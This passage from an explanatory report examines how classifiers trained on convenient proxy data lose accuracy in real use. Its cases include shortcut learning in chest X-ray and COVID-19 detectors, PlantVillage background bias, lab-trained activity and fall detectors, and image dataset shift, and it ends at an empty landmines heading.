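The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the network did on the internal test. At Indiana, all four networks trained on unbalanced sets did worse than the one trained on the balanced set. The evidence for this loss is weaker than for the internal gain, because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases. The 95% confidence intervals there overlap, at 0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced network and 0.552 to 0.730 for the worst network.

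Pooling data from unbalanced hospitals does not always make a classifier worse at other hospitals. In the original experiment, the network trained on both hospitals had the highest AUROC at Indiana of the three networks. Its internal AUROC was still a poor estimate of its performance there, because it was more than 0.1 too high.

### COVID-19 X-rays

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many developers used datasets in which class was completely confounded with source. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, point to several published detectors with all their positives from one source and all their negatives from another. They assembled a similar dataset, with 112,120 negatives from NIH and 408 COVID-19 X-rays from scientific publications and websites. Networks trained on it performed well on held-back images but lost half of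 their predictive performance on X-rays from the region of Valencia in Spain.

Networks trained on the Valencia data also did well on internal test data but poorly on the other dataset, although the researchers had expected these data to be less confounded because both classes came from the same region. The Valencia negatives came from a single hospital, while the positives came from several hospitals and a different period. These smaller differences were apparently enough to confound the data.

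DeGrave and colleagues considered other explanations for the loss. Simpler models had the same problem, so the size of the network did not explain it. Concept shift could also have caused the loss, because X-rays chosen for publication tend to show clear signs of COVID-19, while some of the Valencia patients had tested positive without visible lung damage. The researchers therefore counted a Valencia X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease, but the loss remained.

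They also edited images to see which features the networks were using. When they swapped the left-or-right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size almost never had as large an effect. When they moved the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners, where shoulders tended to appear in the positives, the odds rose about 700-fold. These figures come from individual images, so they show that the networks could use such features but not how often they did.

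Some COVID-19 datasets took their negatives from X-rays of children, while their COVID-19 patients were mostly adults. A network could then score well by recognising a child's chest. Using adults with other illnesses as negatives removes the age difference, but their X-rays may come from a different period. *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images* (2021) used 655 X-rays of COVID-19 patients and 1,069 X-rays of patients who had other kinds of pneumonia before COVID-19 emerged. Any change in equipment or procedure between the two periods would also separate the classes.

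The problem was widespread. *Challenges of AI driven diagnosis of chest X-rays transmitted through smart phones* cites work by Pedrosa and colleagues in which COVID-19 detectors did well on the dataset they were trained on and much worse on others. It also cites a systematic review by Roberts and colleagues, who concluded that methodological flaws and bias made the published models unsuitable for clinical use.

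### Leaves identified by their backgrounds

Shortcuts can also arise when all the images come from one project and one camera. PlantVillage, the most widely studied collection of plant disease images, has 54,305 photographs of single leaves on a plain grey or black background, divided into 38 classes by crop and disease. Studies have reported accuracies above 98% for many classifiers trained on it.

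*Uncovering bias in the PlantVillage dataset* (Noyan, 2022) reduced every photograph to eight background pixels, four from the corners and four from the middle of the sides. These pixels contain no information about disease, yet a random forest trained on them correctly classified 49.0% of new images. Guessing among 38 equally common classes would be right 2.6% of the time. The same procedure on handwritten digits gave 11.7%, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

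Noyan attributes the result to capture bias, meaning differences between classes in lighting, equipment and the photographer's habits. The experiment shows that the background predicts the class, but not that the published classifiers relied on it. To measure how much a particular classifier depends on the background, *Background Bias Assessment and Mitigation in Plant Disease Detection* (2026) proposes testing it on the original image, the leaf alone and the background alone, then calculating a coefficient of background dependence. The paper presents this as the first measurement of background bias in plant disease recognition, although Noyan had measured it four years earlier.

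### Known patients compared with healthy volunteers

In diagnostic studies that compare known patients with healthy volunteers, the two groups similarly come from different places and differ in many ways besides the disease. These studies also have an unrealistic case mix.

Two teams, one led by Lijmer and the other by Rutjes, measured how much such choices inflate reported accuracy, using the diagnostic odds ratio. This is the odds of a positive test result among people with the disease divided by the odds among people without it. A test with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity has odds of 4 to 1 in the first group and 1 to 4 in the second, so its diagnostic odds ratio is 16. As *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains, the teams compared studies with a particular flaw to studies without it. A relative diagnostic odds ratio above 1 means that studies with the flaw reported higher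 accuracy.

Rutjes's team examined 487 studies from 31 meta-analyses. Studies that compared severe cases with healthy controls had a relative diagnostic odds ratio of 4.9, the highest of any design feature. For the test above, that would raise the diagnostic odds ratio from 16 to about 78, equivalent to raising sensitivity and specificity from 80% to about 90%. But the 95% confidence interval for the relative ratio is 0.6 to 37.3, which corresponds to a sensitivity and specificity between 76% and 96%, so the size of the effect is very uncertain, and there may be no effect.

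In *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests*, Lijmer's team also concluded that studies with unrepresentative patients were especially likely to overestimate accuracy. However, *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* points out that the relative odds ratio can stay near 1 even when a flaw raises sensitivity and lowers specificity, or the reverse.

Selecting patients and controls separately remains common in some areas. *The diagnostic accuracy of serological tests for Lyme borreliosis in Europe* covers 57 studies that did this and only 18 that did not. The reviewers rated all 57 at high risk of bias in how the studies selected people.

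Taking patients and controls from different sources sometimes makes little difference. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* repeated its analysis without four studies that had recruited controls not suspected of having the disease. The remaining five gave a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%, and the reviewers judged that overall performance had not materially changed. With so few studies, the sensitivity estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 59% to 92%. The results may have been stable because these tests detect DNA from the tuberculosis bacterium, which is absent in both healthy people and people with other back complaints.

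### Why more of the same data does not help

If the developer in the invented example collected 100 times as much data in the same proportions, the source would still predict the label 90% of the time, and an internal test still wouldn't reveal the 50% result.

More data can make a subtle shortcut easier to learn. When Liu and He increased the number of training images from 10,000 to a million per collection, accuracy at identifying which collection an image came from rose from 72.4% to 84.7%. Standard techniques for preventing memorisation, such as random cropping, also raised accuracy, because the collections differed in ways that also held for new images.

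Adding a new source helps only if it breaks the link between source and class. One plant disease classifier had lost most of its accuracy on images from elsewhere, and its developers believed more images and more variety would fix this. Noyan disagrees, citing a later project that expanded PlantVillage from 38 classes to 58. In the expanded set, 28 classes had only laboratory images, 18 had only field images and 12 had both. A classifier that recognises a laboratory background can therefore rule out 18 classes without examining the leaf.

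### Remedies and their limits

The most direct remedy is to collect both classes from every source in the same proportions. In the experiment by Zech and colleagues, the network trained on balanced hospitals had nearly the same AUROC internally and at Indiana. Its internal AUROC was the lowest of the five, but it was the only one that realistically indicated performance elsewhere.

Partly balancing the sources can also help. If source A supplied 70% of the positives and 30% of the negatives in the invented example, the source would multiply the odds by only 2.3, while the genuine sign would multiply them by 4. The best classifier would then follow the sign and be right 80% of the time in both populations. Its scores would still be somewhat higher for source A, which could matter at a stricter threshold.

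Developers who cannot collect more data can give the rare combinations more weight. In the original example, the 100 negatives from source A and the 100 positives from source B would each count nine times. This breaks the link between source and class but makes the results depend heavily on those 200 examples. By the usual formula for effective sample size (the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights), the 2,000 examples would be worth about 720 equally weighted ones. Weighting can't help when a combination is missing, as in the COVID-19 datasets with one source per class. DeGrave and colleagues note that unsupervised domain adaptation fails there too. Methods such as DANN try to remove the differences between sources, which here would also remove the differences between classes.

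For diagnostic tests, *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research* recommends drawing both groups from a single cohort of people suspected of having the disease. The researchers tried this on patients with suspected deep vein thrombosis. The accuracy estimates, averaged over 100 simulated samples, were similar to those from the whole cohort, although fewer patients needed the test under study.

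Balancing requires knowing what the sources are, and a single hospital can contain several. Zech and colleagues found that a network could tell Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency department X-rays with 100% accuracy. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was also more common among inpatients (41.1%) than among emergency patients (32.8%). The researchers discovered the equipment difference only after inspecting the images by hand.

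Matching means choosing negatives that resemble the positives in age, sex, equipment or date. It can remove shortcuts based on these features, but not those based on features that nobody recorded. For this reason, DeGrave and colleagues want dataset publishers to routinely report details of patients, hospitals and image processing.

Masking removes the parts of an image that should not matter, such as the background or the area outside the lungs. It works only if the shortcut is confined to those parts. Noyan measured the blur in each PlantVillage image and tried to predict the class from that number alone. Accuracy was 11.7% for whole images and still 10.0% for leaves without their backgrounds. This is weaker evidence than the eight-pixel result, because the 2.6% chance level assumes classes of equal size, but it suggests that capture conditions affect the leaf as well as the background.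 For chest X-rays, *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* reports that Bassi and Attux isolated the lungs before classification and still found a bias between databases.

Developers can also test a classifier separately within each source. In the invented example, the classifier that uses only the source gives every example from source A the same score, so its AUROC within that source is 0.5. Zech and colleagues' classifier had an AUROC of 0.931 on both sources combined, but 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH. This test requires examples of both classes from each source, and it can still miss shortcuts within a source, such as a scanner used mainly for the sickest patients.

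An external test can miss a shortcut that also exists in the new data. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both their datasets. If either is related to COVID-19 in both places, a network that relies on it will pass the external test. Zech and colleagues note that doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so a network may learn to detect the tube. Such a network could do well at any hospital where many patients have already been treated, but it would miss new patients in the emergency department who do not yet have a tube.

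## How well do classifiers trained on laboratory movement data work in daily life?

With wearable motion sensors, data for every class usually come from the same individuals wearing the same device, so a classifier can rarely tell the classes apart by their source. Classifiers trained on such data can still fail outside the laboratory. In *Augmenting biologging with supervised machine learning to study in situ behavior*, Fannjiang, Mooney and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier to tell whether a jellyfish was swimming or drifting. They glued sensors to four jellyfish in a large test tank and eight in Monterey Bay, California, and used video from an underwater robot to label the recordings. In the tank, the classifier was 99.4% accurate, with 90.3% recall and 87.4% precision for drifting. In the bay, it was 96.3% accurate, but its recall and precision for drifting were both zero.

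Drifting was so rare that the tank-trained classifier could miss all of it and still have high overall accuracy. The jellyfish were drifting in only 17 of the 1,245 short stretches of movement in the labelled sea recordings, so a classifier that always answered "swimming" would have been right 98.6% of the time. The tank-trained classifier made about 46 errors, missing all 17 stretches of drifting and labelling about 29 stretches of swimming as drifting. Its recall for drifting is uncertain because there were so few examples. Even if the 17 stretches were independent, an exact 95% confidence interval would run from zero to about 20%.

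Fannjiang and colleagues then trained a classifier on the tank and sea recordings together. It had a precision of 74.3% and a recall of 76.4% in cross-validation (repeatedly training on most of the data and testing on the rest) on the pooled recordings. These recordings contained 85 stretches of drifting, 68 of them from the tank. A recall of 76.4% is about 65 of those 85 stretches, so the classifier could have reached it without finding any of the drifting at sea. The experiment shows that tank data alone were inadequate, but not how well the classifier trained on the combined data worked at sea.

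During a typical stretch, the jellyfish turned by 11.6 degrees in the tank and 5.6 degrees in the sea, and their peak acceleration was also higher in the tank. A much simpler classifier, which labelled a stretch as swimming if the overall acceleration exceeded a threshold, also failed in the sea, where its recall was zero, compared with 81.1% in the tank.

### How an accelerometer classifier is built

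An accelerometer measures acceleration along three axes, often 100 times a second. Developers cut the signal into windows, usually a few seconds long, and summarise each window with numbers called features. The fall detector in *Validation of accuracy of SVM-based fall detection system* uses only six features, the mean and variance of the acceleration along each axis over 2.5 seconds. Other classifiers add measures such as the dominant frequency, which helps identify the rhythm of steps. Neural networks can learn their own features from the raw signal.

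Each training window also needs a label. For *Machine Learning Models for Classifying Physical Activity in Free-Living Preschool Children*, Ahmadi, Pavey and Trost (2020) filmed 31 children at play and sorted their movements into five classes, such as walking, running and sedentary behaviour. Two observers who labelled the same five videos agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86. In a laboratory, participants can follow a script, so researchers already know which activity comes next and have less to label from video.

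A window of movement data that contains two activities normally gets the label of the activity that fills more of it. In the children's recordings, 9.2% of one-second windows contained more than one activity, compared with 50.2% of 15-second windows. Ahmadi and colleagues therefore expected short windows to work better, but accuracy rose with window length, though it improved little beyond ten seconds.

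Following a script changes how often people do each activity and for how long. Awais, Palmerini and colleagues (2016), in *Performance Evaluation of State of the Art Systems for Physical Activity Classification*, recorded older adults following instructions in a laboratory furnished as a home, and again during their own routines later the same day. Sitting made up about 30% of the laboratory recordings and 55% of the everyday ones. Spells of sitting lasted an average of 8.5 seconds in the laboratory and 97 seconds in daily life.

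Instructions can also change how people move. Albert, Azeze and colleagues (2017), in *In-lab versus at-home activity recognition in ambulatory subjects*, note that patients in a clinic often move in a stereotyped way, unlike their normal movement. Laboratory sessions also leave out many activities, so some movements at home may be unlike any in the classifier's training data.

### Older adults, patients and young children

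Awais and colleagues compared three published systems for recognising sitting, standing, walking and lying. They retrained each system on their own recordings and tested it on people whose data they had left out of the training set. Because they had labelled data from both settings, they could separate the effect of laboratory training from the greater difficulty of everyday recordings. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

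| System and sensors | Trained and tested in laboratory | Trained in laboratory, tested in daily life | Trained and tested in daily life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleland, lower back only | 79.8 | 73.3 | 80.9 |
| Leutheuser, lower back only | 84.4 | 77.8 | 78.0 |
| Bao, lower back only | 78.0 | 70.3 | 75.3 |
| Cleland, several sensors | 96.4 | 92.3 | 95.4 |
| Leutheuser, several sensors | 83.7 | 77.7 | 77.5 |
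| Bao, several sensors | 94.7 | 90.6 | 93.4 |

The laboratory-trained systems lost 6.5 to 7.7 points of accuracy in daily life with one sensor, and 4.1 to 6.0 with several. The last column shows how much everyday training data would have raised accuracy, which is the fairer comparison for a developer deciding what data to collect. The single-sensor Cleland system would have gained 7.6 points and the Bao system 5.0. The Leutheuser system would have gained only 0.2, so nearly all of its loss came from the everyday recordings being harder to classify.

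The gains may also reflect the amount of data, since there were about 24 hours of everyday recordings and only 5.5 hours from the laboratory. The study included only 16 people. Accuracy also varied widely between activities, which the overall figures don't show. With several sensors, the laboratory-trained Cleland system correctly identified nearly all of the sitting in daily life but labelled 39% of the walking as standing.

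Albert and colleagues found a much larger loss of accuracy in 13 people with incomplete spinal cord injuries, who could still walk. Each wore one sensor at the waist, and the classifier had to distinguish lying, sitting, standing, walking, climbing stairs and moving in a wheelchair. A classifier trained on laboratory recordings was 91.6% accurate in the laboratory but only 54.6% accurate on recordings from the participants' homes, while one trained on home recordings reached 85.9%. The two training sets were similar in size, at 1,170 and 1,089 ten-second clips, so the amount of data does not explain the difference.

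This is also a like-with-like comparison, but participants at home carried out a fixed sequence of activities three times a day, unsupervised, rather than behaving spontaneously. There was no video, so a researcher labelled the activities from the acceleration signal and the expected order. Any labelling mistakes would have made the laboratory-trained classifier look worse. The home-trained classifier benefited because the fixed order made the home recordings more uniform, and because clips from the same person could appear in both its training and test data. Its 85.9% accuracy is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on a new patient.

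The same group had previously found a similar pattern when a classifier was used on a different population rather than in a different place. A phone-based classifier trained on people without Parkinson's disease was 96.1% accurate for them but 60.3% accurate for patients. Training on patients raised the accuracy for patients to 92.2%.

For preschool children, the evidence comes from separate studies. Ahmadi and colleagues trained models on free play and reported F-scores, calculated as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) and averaged over the five activity classes. These models scored 80.6% with a wrist sensor and 85.9% with a hip sensor. Earlier models trained on laboratory data had scored 60.2% and 64.4%, respectively, when tested on free play. The laboratory-trained models recognised only 8% to 15% of the walking, while the models trained on free play recognised 68% to 82%.

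These differences of about 20 points cannot be attributed entirely to the training data, because the new models also used information from neighbouring windows. This extra information accounted for part of the improvement for the wrist sensor, but it made no significant difference for the hip sensor with windows of five seconds or longer, so most of the hip improvement probably came from the training data. Even these recordings were somewhat artificial, because each child played for 20 minutes at a place a parent chose, with toys the researchers supplied.

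### Losses across the wider literature

*Machine and Deep Learning for Detection of Moderate-to-Vigorous Physical Activity* (Zi, van de Ven et al., 2026) reviewed 40 studies of classifiers that detect activity at least as strenuous as brisk walking. Conventional machine learning methods had F-scores 8.0 to 13.3 points lower and accuracies 6.6 to 12.2 points lower in daily life than in the laboratory. Random forests had the smallest differences and simple neural networks the largest.

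However, Zi and colleagues calculated these figures by comparing the average results of different studies, which varied in their participants, sensors and definitions of exercise. Some of the models tested in daily life had also been trained on everyday recordings. The range therefore describes how much lower published results tend to be in daily life, and the drop for a given laboratory-trained classifier could be larger or smaller.

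Most studies still don't test classifiers outside the laboratory. Of the 45 analyses in the review, 15 used only everyday recordings and four used both everyday and laboratory recordings, 42.2% in total. Zi and colleagues also cite an earlier estimate that only 10% of studies validate their models in the real world.

Pretraining might reduce the loss. A network first learns general patterns from a large collection of recordings, often without activity labels, and then learns the activities from a smaller labelled set. If the large collection comes from daily life, the network will have trained on many kinds of movement that a laboratory script leaves out. But pretraining without labels cannot teach it which activity each of these belongs to.

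Zi and colleagues report that pretrained networks are now common in this field, and some have done well in daily life. One network that combined two architectures reached an F-score of 98.4%. But that network and several others were trained on labelled everyday recordings, mainly from Capture-24, a public dataset of about 150 adults who wore a wrist sensor and a camera. Their scores therefore don't measure how well networks trained on laboratory labels work in daily life. The only deep-learning study that used both laboratory and everyday recordings involved 24 young children and reported an F-score of 53.3%.

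A direct test of pretraining would be to train two copies of a network on the same laboratory labels, after pretraining only one of them on everyday recordings, and compare their accuracy in daily life. The review contains no such comparison, so it is still unclear whether pretraining reduces the loss of accuracy.

### Captive animals and free-roaming animals

Wilson, Schoeman and colleagues (2025), in *Practical guidelines for validation of supervised machine learning models*, reviewed 119 studies that used accelerometers to classify animal behaviour. They also compiled a table of six studies that applied captive-trained models to free-roaming animals:

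| Animal | Accuracy in captivity | Result on free-roaming animals |
|---|---|---|
| Jellyfish | 99% | Captive-trained model did not detect drifting |
| Fox | 88% to 96% | Two models labelled everything as grooming, while a neural network detected several behaviours |
| Polar bear | Not measured | Model detected only stationary behaviour |
| Open-water fish | 94% | Model detected no swimming in three of five fish |
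| Pangolin | 85% | Model gave a plausible division of time between behaviours |
| Cat | F-score of 96% | Some models missed grooming and feeding, while others detected them |

Wilson and colleagues suggest that the free-roaming fish produced a stronger signal than in the training data because they were large. In the polar bear study, models trained on wild bears could distinguish energetic behaviours that the model trained on captive bears could not.

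The high accuracies in captivity may be inflated. Of the 119 studies, 47% tested their models only on random splits of the recordings, a test that proved too easy in the study of goats and ibex. A model tested this way might also do worse on a new captive animal, so the move to the wild may not explain the whole drop in accuracy.

Except in the jellyfish study, the data from free-roaming animals in this table generally lack observed labels, so researchers have to judge whether the classifier's output is plausible. Output that shows a fox grooming all the time can be strong evidence that the classifier failed. Plausible output is much weaker evidence that it worked, because a classifier can get the overall proportions right while mislabeling individual windows. Suppose a pangolin forages in 300 of 1,000 windows, and a classifier flags 300 windows as foraging but is right about only 100 of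 them. Its estimate of 30% foraging is exactly right, but its sensitivity is only 33%.

The jellyfish classifier labelled about 2.3% of the sea recordings as drifting, and the true figure was 1.4%, but every stretch it labelled as drifting was actually swimming. Among the individual jellyfish that drifted at all on video, the share of time spent drifting ranged from 0.5% to 4.3%. Without video to check the labels, the 2.3% estimate would have looked reasonable.

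Researchers also need prior knowledge of how the animal behaves to judge whether a result is plausible. If a model trained on captive animals gives a surprising result, they cannot easily tell whether it reflects real behaviour in the wild or an error. The pangolin result is encouraging, but establishing the model's accuracy would require labelled recordings from wild pangolins.

Wilson and colleagues state that human studies consistently report a 20% to 30% decrease in performance when researchers use laboratory-trained models in daily life. The decreases described above vary more, from 4.1 points in the older adults with several sensors to 37.0 points in the people with spinal cord injuries.

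### Staged falls and real falls

Most early fall detectors used fixed thresholds. In a typical design, the alarm goes off if total acceleration drops as the body falls, then rises sharply on impact, and the sensor's angle afterwards indicates that the person is lying down. Developers usually chose the thresholds using data from volunteers who fell onto mats. In these conditions, several of the detectors that Bagalà and colleagues later tested on real falls had a reported specificity of 100%, with sensitivities from 76% to 100%.

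Real falls are more varied than simulated ones. People who fall by accident try to recover their balance or soften the impact, while volunteers fall on purpose and know they will land on something soft. In 9 of the 32 real falls that Bagalà and colleagues collected, the person hit a wall, a desk, a bed or other furniture before or instead of the floor. A detector that requires a hard impact followed by a lying posture could miss such a fall.

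One published detector required a peak acceleration of at least 3.52 g to register a fall, where 1 g is the acceleration due to gravity. Bagalà and colleagues lowered this threshold to 1.79 g, the smallest peak in the real falls, before their test. Some of the difference may be because the original study placed the sensor on the chest, while theirs placed it on the lower back.

The thirteen detectors missed 43% of the real falls on average, but their performance varied widely, and the highest reported sensitivity was 82.8%. In day-long recordings from three people who had fallen, the number of false alarms ranged from 3 to 85. Even people at high risk do not fall several times on most days, so nearly all alarms would be false.

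*Validation of accuracy of SVM-based fall detection system* trained its detector on more carefully designed laboratory data. Ten young adults acted out seven common types of fall, five types of near-fall and eight everyday activities, three times each. The detector caught 8 of 10 real falls and raised 36 false alarms in about 386 hours of recordings from older adults, or roughly one false alarm every 11 hours. About 18% of its alarms were for real falls.

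The newer detector's specificity of 99.9% is not directly comparable with the average of 83.0% for the thirteen earlier detectors, because the later study included periods of rest and Bagalà and colleagues excluded them. They calculated specificity only from the 1,170 of 10,050 minutes with substantial movement, since including rest would have made every detector look better. False alarms per day are a fairer comparison. Among patients with the disease that most people in the earlier study had, the newer detector raised about 3.6 false alarms per day, close to the lowest count for the older detectors. It may therefore be a smaller advance than it appears from the specificities.

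Testing on young volunteers also made the false alarm rate look misleadingly low. Five of them wore the sensors during everyday activities for 28.6 hours, and the detector raised no false alarms. It did raise false alarms in older adults, but at the rate observed in them, fewer than three would be expected in that time, so the sample is too small to show that young adults trigger fewer.

Recordings of real falls can also come from an unrepresentative group. In the study by Bagalà and colleagues, 30 of the 32 falls came from nine people with progressive supranuclear palsy, a rare brain disease that causes frequent falls. In the later study, nine of the ten falls came from patients with the same disease. These recordings are still proxy data for the many older people who fall for other reasons.

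A commercial device also performed poorly in everyday use. Lipsitz and colleagues tested a Philips fall-detection pendant on nursing home residents for six months. It detected 17 of 89 falls, a sensitivity of 19%, and raised 111 false alarms, which gives a precision of 13%. Without details of how Philips developed the pendant, we cannot tell how much of the poor performance came from staged training data.

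Researchers have since collected more real falls and moved towards using them for both development and testing. *Methods for the Real-World Evaluation of Fall Detection Technology* (Broadley, Klenk and colleagues, 2018) reviews 22 articles on real-world tests and attributes the poor results of detectors built on simulations to the narrow range of situations they cover. *Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Using Machine Learning* (Palmerini, Klenk and colleagues, 2020) describes detectors trained and tested on 143 real falls, the largest collection at the time.

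Staged falls are still common in research. *The technological frontier in fall management for older adults with dementia*, a 2026 review, describes wearable detectors with accuracies of 95% to 100% on simulated falls. Most of the wearable systems it covers had been tested on healthy volunteers, although the intended users have dementia.

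## How well do classifiers trained on convenient images work in the field?

Image classifiers also lose accuracy when the target images come from a different source than the training images. Some differences are obvious, such as a new camera or a cluttered background, but accuracy can fall even when researchers try to keep everything the same. The studies use different measures, so we cannot rank the losses exactly, but the largest occurred where the target differed from the proxy in many ways.

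### Repeating a dataset

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled images that researchers have long used to compare classifiers. They followed the original procedures closely, but classifiers were still significantly less accurate on the new test sets.

The loss of accuracy probably came from some unintended difference between the old and new images, though this design cannot show what that difference is. A less likely cause is that researchers had reused the original test sets for years and kept the models that scored best on them. If this had adapted the models to those particular images, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy, but they lost less than older ones.

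Lu, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *The Cells Out of Sample (COOS) dataset and benchmarks*, introduced known changes in stages. They collected 132,209 microscope images of mouse cells, each stained with one of seven fluorescent proteins that mark different parts of the cell. The classifier had to identify the protein. The cells grew in small wells on plates, and the training images came from four plates for each class. Four test sets differed from them by increasing amounts:

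| Test set | Difference from the training images | Images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random held-back images from the same plates | 10,364 |
| 2 | Different wells on the same plates | 17,021 |
| 3 | Different plates on other days, usually months apart | 32,596 |
| 4 | A different plate, day and microscope | 30,772 |

The best networks had an error rate of about 1% on the first two sets, even though Lu and colleagues took the second set from wells at the edges of the plates, which are more exposed to environmental changes. All the classifiers did much worse on the last two sets. Repeating the experiment on another day was therefore enough to reduce accuracy, although any difference between the days could have contributed. The fourth set came from both a different day and a different microscope, so it does not isolate the effect of the microscope.

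For one network, most of the drop in accuracy came from a single class. Its sensitivity for early endosomes, which sort material entering the cell, fell from 98.9% on the first test set to 68.4% on the fourth. Sensitivity for each of the other six classes stayed above 97%. The average error over the seven classes was therefore between 4.5% and 7.1%, and early endosomes contributed 4.5 points of it. With hundreds of classes, the same failure would barely have changed the average.

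A common mistake among the classifiers Lu and colleagues examined was to confuse early endosomes with two similar-looking structures. Distinctive classes generally remained easy to recognise. A small change in the images can therefore have little effect on most classes but a large effect on those already hard to separate.

### The same camera on other days

Lu and colleagues removed defective images by hand, but a camera in the field records whatever passes in front of it. In *Producing Plankton Classifiers that are Robust to Dataset Shift* (2024), Chen, Kyathanahally and colleagues tested classifiers on images from an underwater camera in Greifensee, a Swiss lake. Their training collection had 29,499 images in 35 classes, mostly types of plankton but also dirt, fish and unidentifiable objects. MobileNet, a small network, was 92% accurate on held-back images from this collection and 77% on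 images from ten other days.

The ten days fell within a two-year gap in the training images. The network was trained on images from both before and after the gap, so ageing of the camera is unlikely to be the main cause. The camera, its depth and its location stayed the same, which rules out a change of site or equipment.

Both the class proportions and the appearance of class members changed between the training images and the test days. Chen and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to the change in appearance. This is a change in p(x | y), so prevalence shift alone cannot explain the loss. Plankton of one species can look different when nutrients are scarce, and cloudy water or a dirty lens can change the images of every species. The experiment does not separate these causes.

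How people assemble a dataset can also change the case mix. Chen and colleagues note that dataset builders may search for extra examples of rare classes, discard junk, or leave out images the annotator cannot identify. A random sample from a day's recordings includes all three kinds of image. The team added more junk images to the training collection so that a shortage of junk would not explain the result. They also avoided days with algal blooms, when a few species dominate the water, so the 77% may not apply during a bloom.

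Moving a camera also changes the background. *AI landmine detection reveals bigger problems in computer vision testing* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes a 2018 study in which Caltech researchers tested animal detectors at twenty camera-trap sites. The detectors did extremely well at the sites that supplied their training images but poorly at new ones. Accuracy also commonly drops between sites in medicine. The article cites a review of 86 deep-learning algorithms for radiology, 81% of which were less accurate on external data.

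### From prepared leaves to growing crops

Many plant disease classifiers are trained on PlantVillage, where a model can often predict the class from the plain background alone. The dataset also has no images of carrots or of grape leaves with downy mildew, so developers must find other images for those cases.

In *A Smart Camera With Integrated Deep Learning Processing for Disease Detection*, Polder, Blok and colleagues (2025) collected images of three diseases and trained two versions of an object detector, which draws a box around each diseased leaf. They trained the first version on images taken in 2019 and 2020 with cameras other than the system's own, including mobile phones. They made the second by training the first further on images taken in 2021 with the system's own camera. They tested both versions on the same set of 2021 images from an Italian vineyard, a Spanish orchard and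 a French carrot field.

| Disease | Latest training images | Diseased leaves found | Diseased leaves missed | False alarms | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downy mildew in grapes | 2019–2020 | 47 | 58 | 118 | 34.8% |
| Downy mildew in grapes | 2021 | 61 | 44 | 18 | 66.3% |
| Apple scab | 2019–2020 | 6 | 128 | 78 | 5.5% |
| Apple scab | 2021 | 60 | 74 | 72 | 45.1% |
| Alternaria leaf blight in carrots | 2019–2020 | 9 | 169 | 238 | 4.2% |
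| Alternaria leaf blight in carrots | 2021 | 67 | 111 | 73 | 42.1% |

Both F-scores for each disease are field results, so the difference between them shows how much the detector improved when the researchers added images from the target condition. It does not measure a drop from an internal to an external test. For grapes, most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. For apples, the number of false alarms hardly changed, but the detector found ten times as many diseased leaves.

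This comparison is fairer than comparing scores from two different test sets, but it still favours the detectors trained on 2021 images. Those detectors were trained on both collections, and the 2021 images for each disease came from the same place and season as the test images. Their scores may therefore overestimate how well they would work in another vineyard or another year.

Several conditions changed between the two collections, and the experiment does not isolate the effect of any one. In 2021, growers had sprayed the apple trees with copper sulphate, which left a reflective coating absent from the earlier images. Polder and colleagues also blame overlapping leaves, different light and motion blur for the poor results on apples. In carrots, the earlier detector missed tiny, subtle lesions. Camera angle, distance from the crop, and leaf colour and size also varied.

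To compare the collections, Polder and colleagues used UMAP, which plots each image as a point on a map and places similar images close together. The images from earlier years clustered well away from the 2021 images. The map confirms that the collections looked different, but it doesn't show which differences caused the errors. Finding the cause would require changing one condition at a time, for example by photographing the same leaves with both cameras.

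Even the detectors trained on 2021 images missed 42% to 62% of the diseased leaves. Polder and colleagues argue that such a detector could still be useful for spraying. The camera takes many images as it moves, so the detector may find a leaf in one frame after missing it in another. A sprayer also treats an area much larger than one leaf, so it would often reach missed leaves near detected ones.

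### Potato blight and preprocessing

A classifier trained on proxy data can fail in the target condition even when the data contain enough information for that condition. Researchers used a hyperspectral camera, which measures light at many narrow wavelengths, to record potato leaves with late blight in the laboratory. They collected 8,585 spectra from six trays of detached leaves and labelled each spectrum as healthy or as one of five stages of the disease. A logistic regression model trained on 70% of the spectra was 94.1% accurate on the rest, but it could not detect the disease well enough in images of potato plants in the field.

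The researchers then changed the preprocessing by taking the first derivative of each spectrum (the rate at which the amount of light changes with wavelength) and normalising the measurements differently. Accuracy on laboratory spectra fell to 80.8%, but the new model could detect symptoms in the field. Its results agreed closely with visual scores of disease severity (R² = 0.985).

A simple model of the light shows why these steps might help. Suppose a leaf has a spectrum s(w), where w is the wavelength, and the camera records

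m(w) = a × s(w) + b

Here, a is how brightly the light falls on the leaf, and b is stray light that is the same at every wavelength. In the field, both vary with the sun and the angle of the leaf. The first derivative is a × s′(w), so b disappears. Dividing by the overall size of the derivative then removes a, leaving the shape of the spectrum. A classifier that had relied on overall brightness in the laboratory could no longer do so.

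The laboratory spectra were the same before and after the change, so at least part of the initial failure came from how the researchers had processed them. Since they changed both steps together, we cannot tell whether the derivative or the normalisation mattered more. Light in the field may also vary in ways this equation leaves out.

The field test also used only twelve images, covering two potato varieties and high and low levels of disease. A high R² means that the estimates rose and fell with the visual scores, not that the model classified each leaf correctly. Estimates that were always twice the true severity would still have an R² of 1. The researchers added the new preprocessing after the first model failed in the field, so images from another season would provide a more independent test.

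### Landmines

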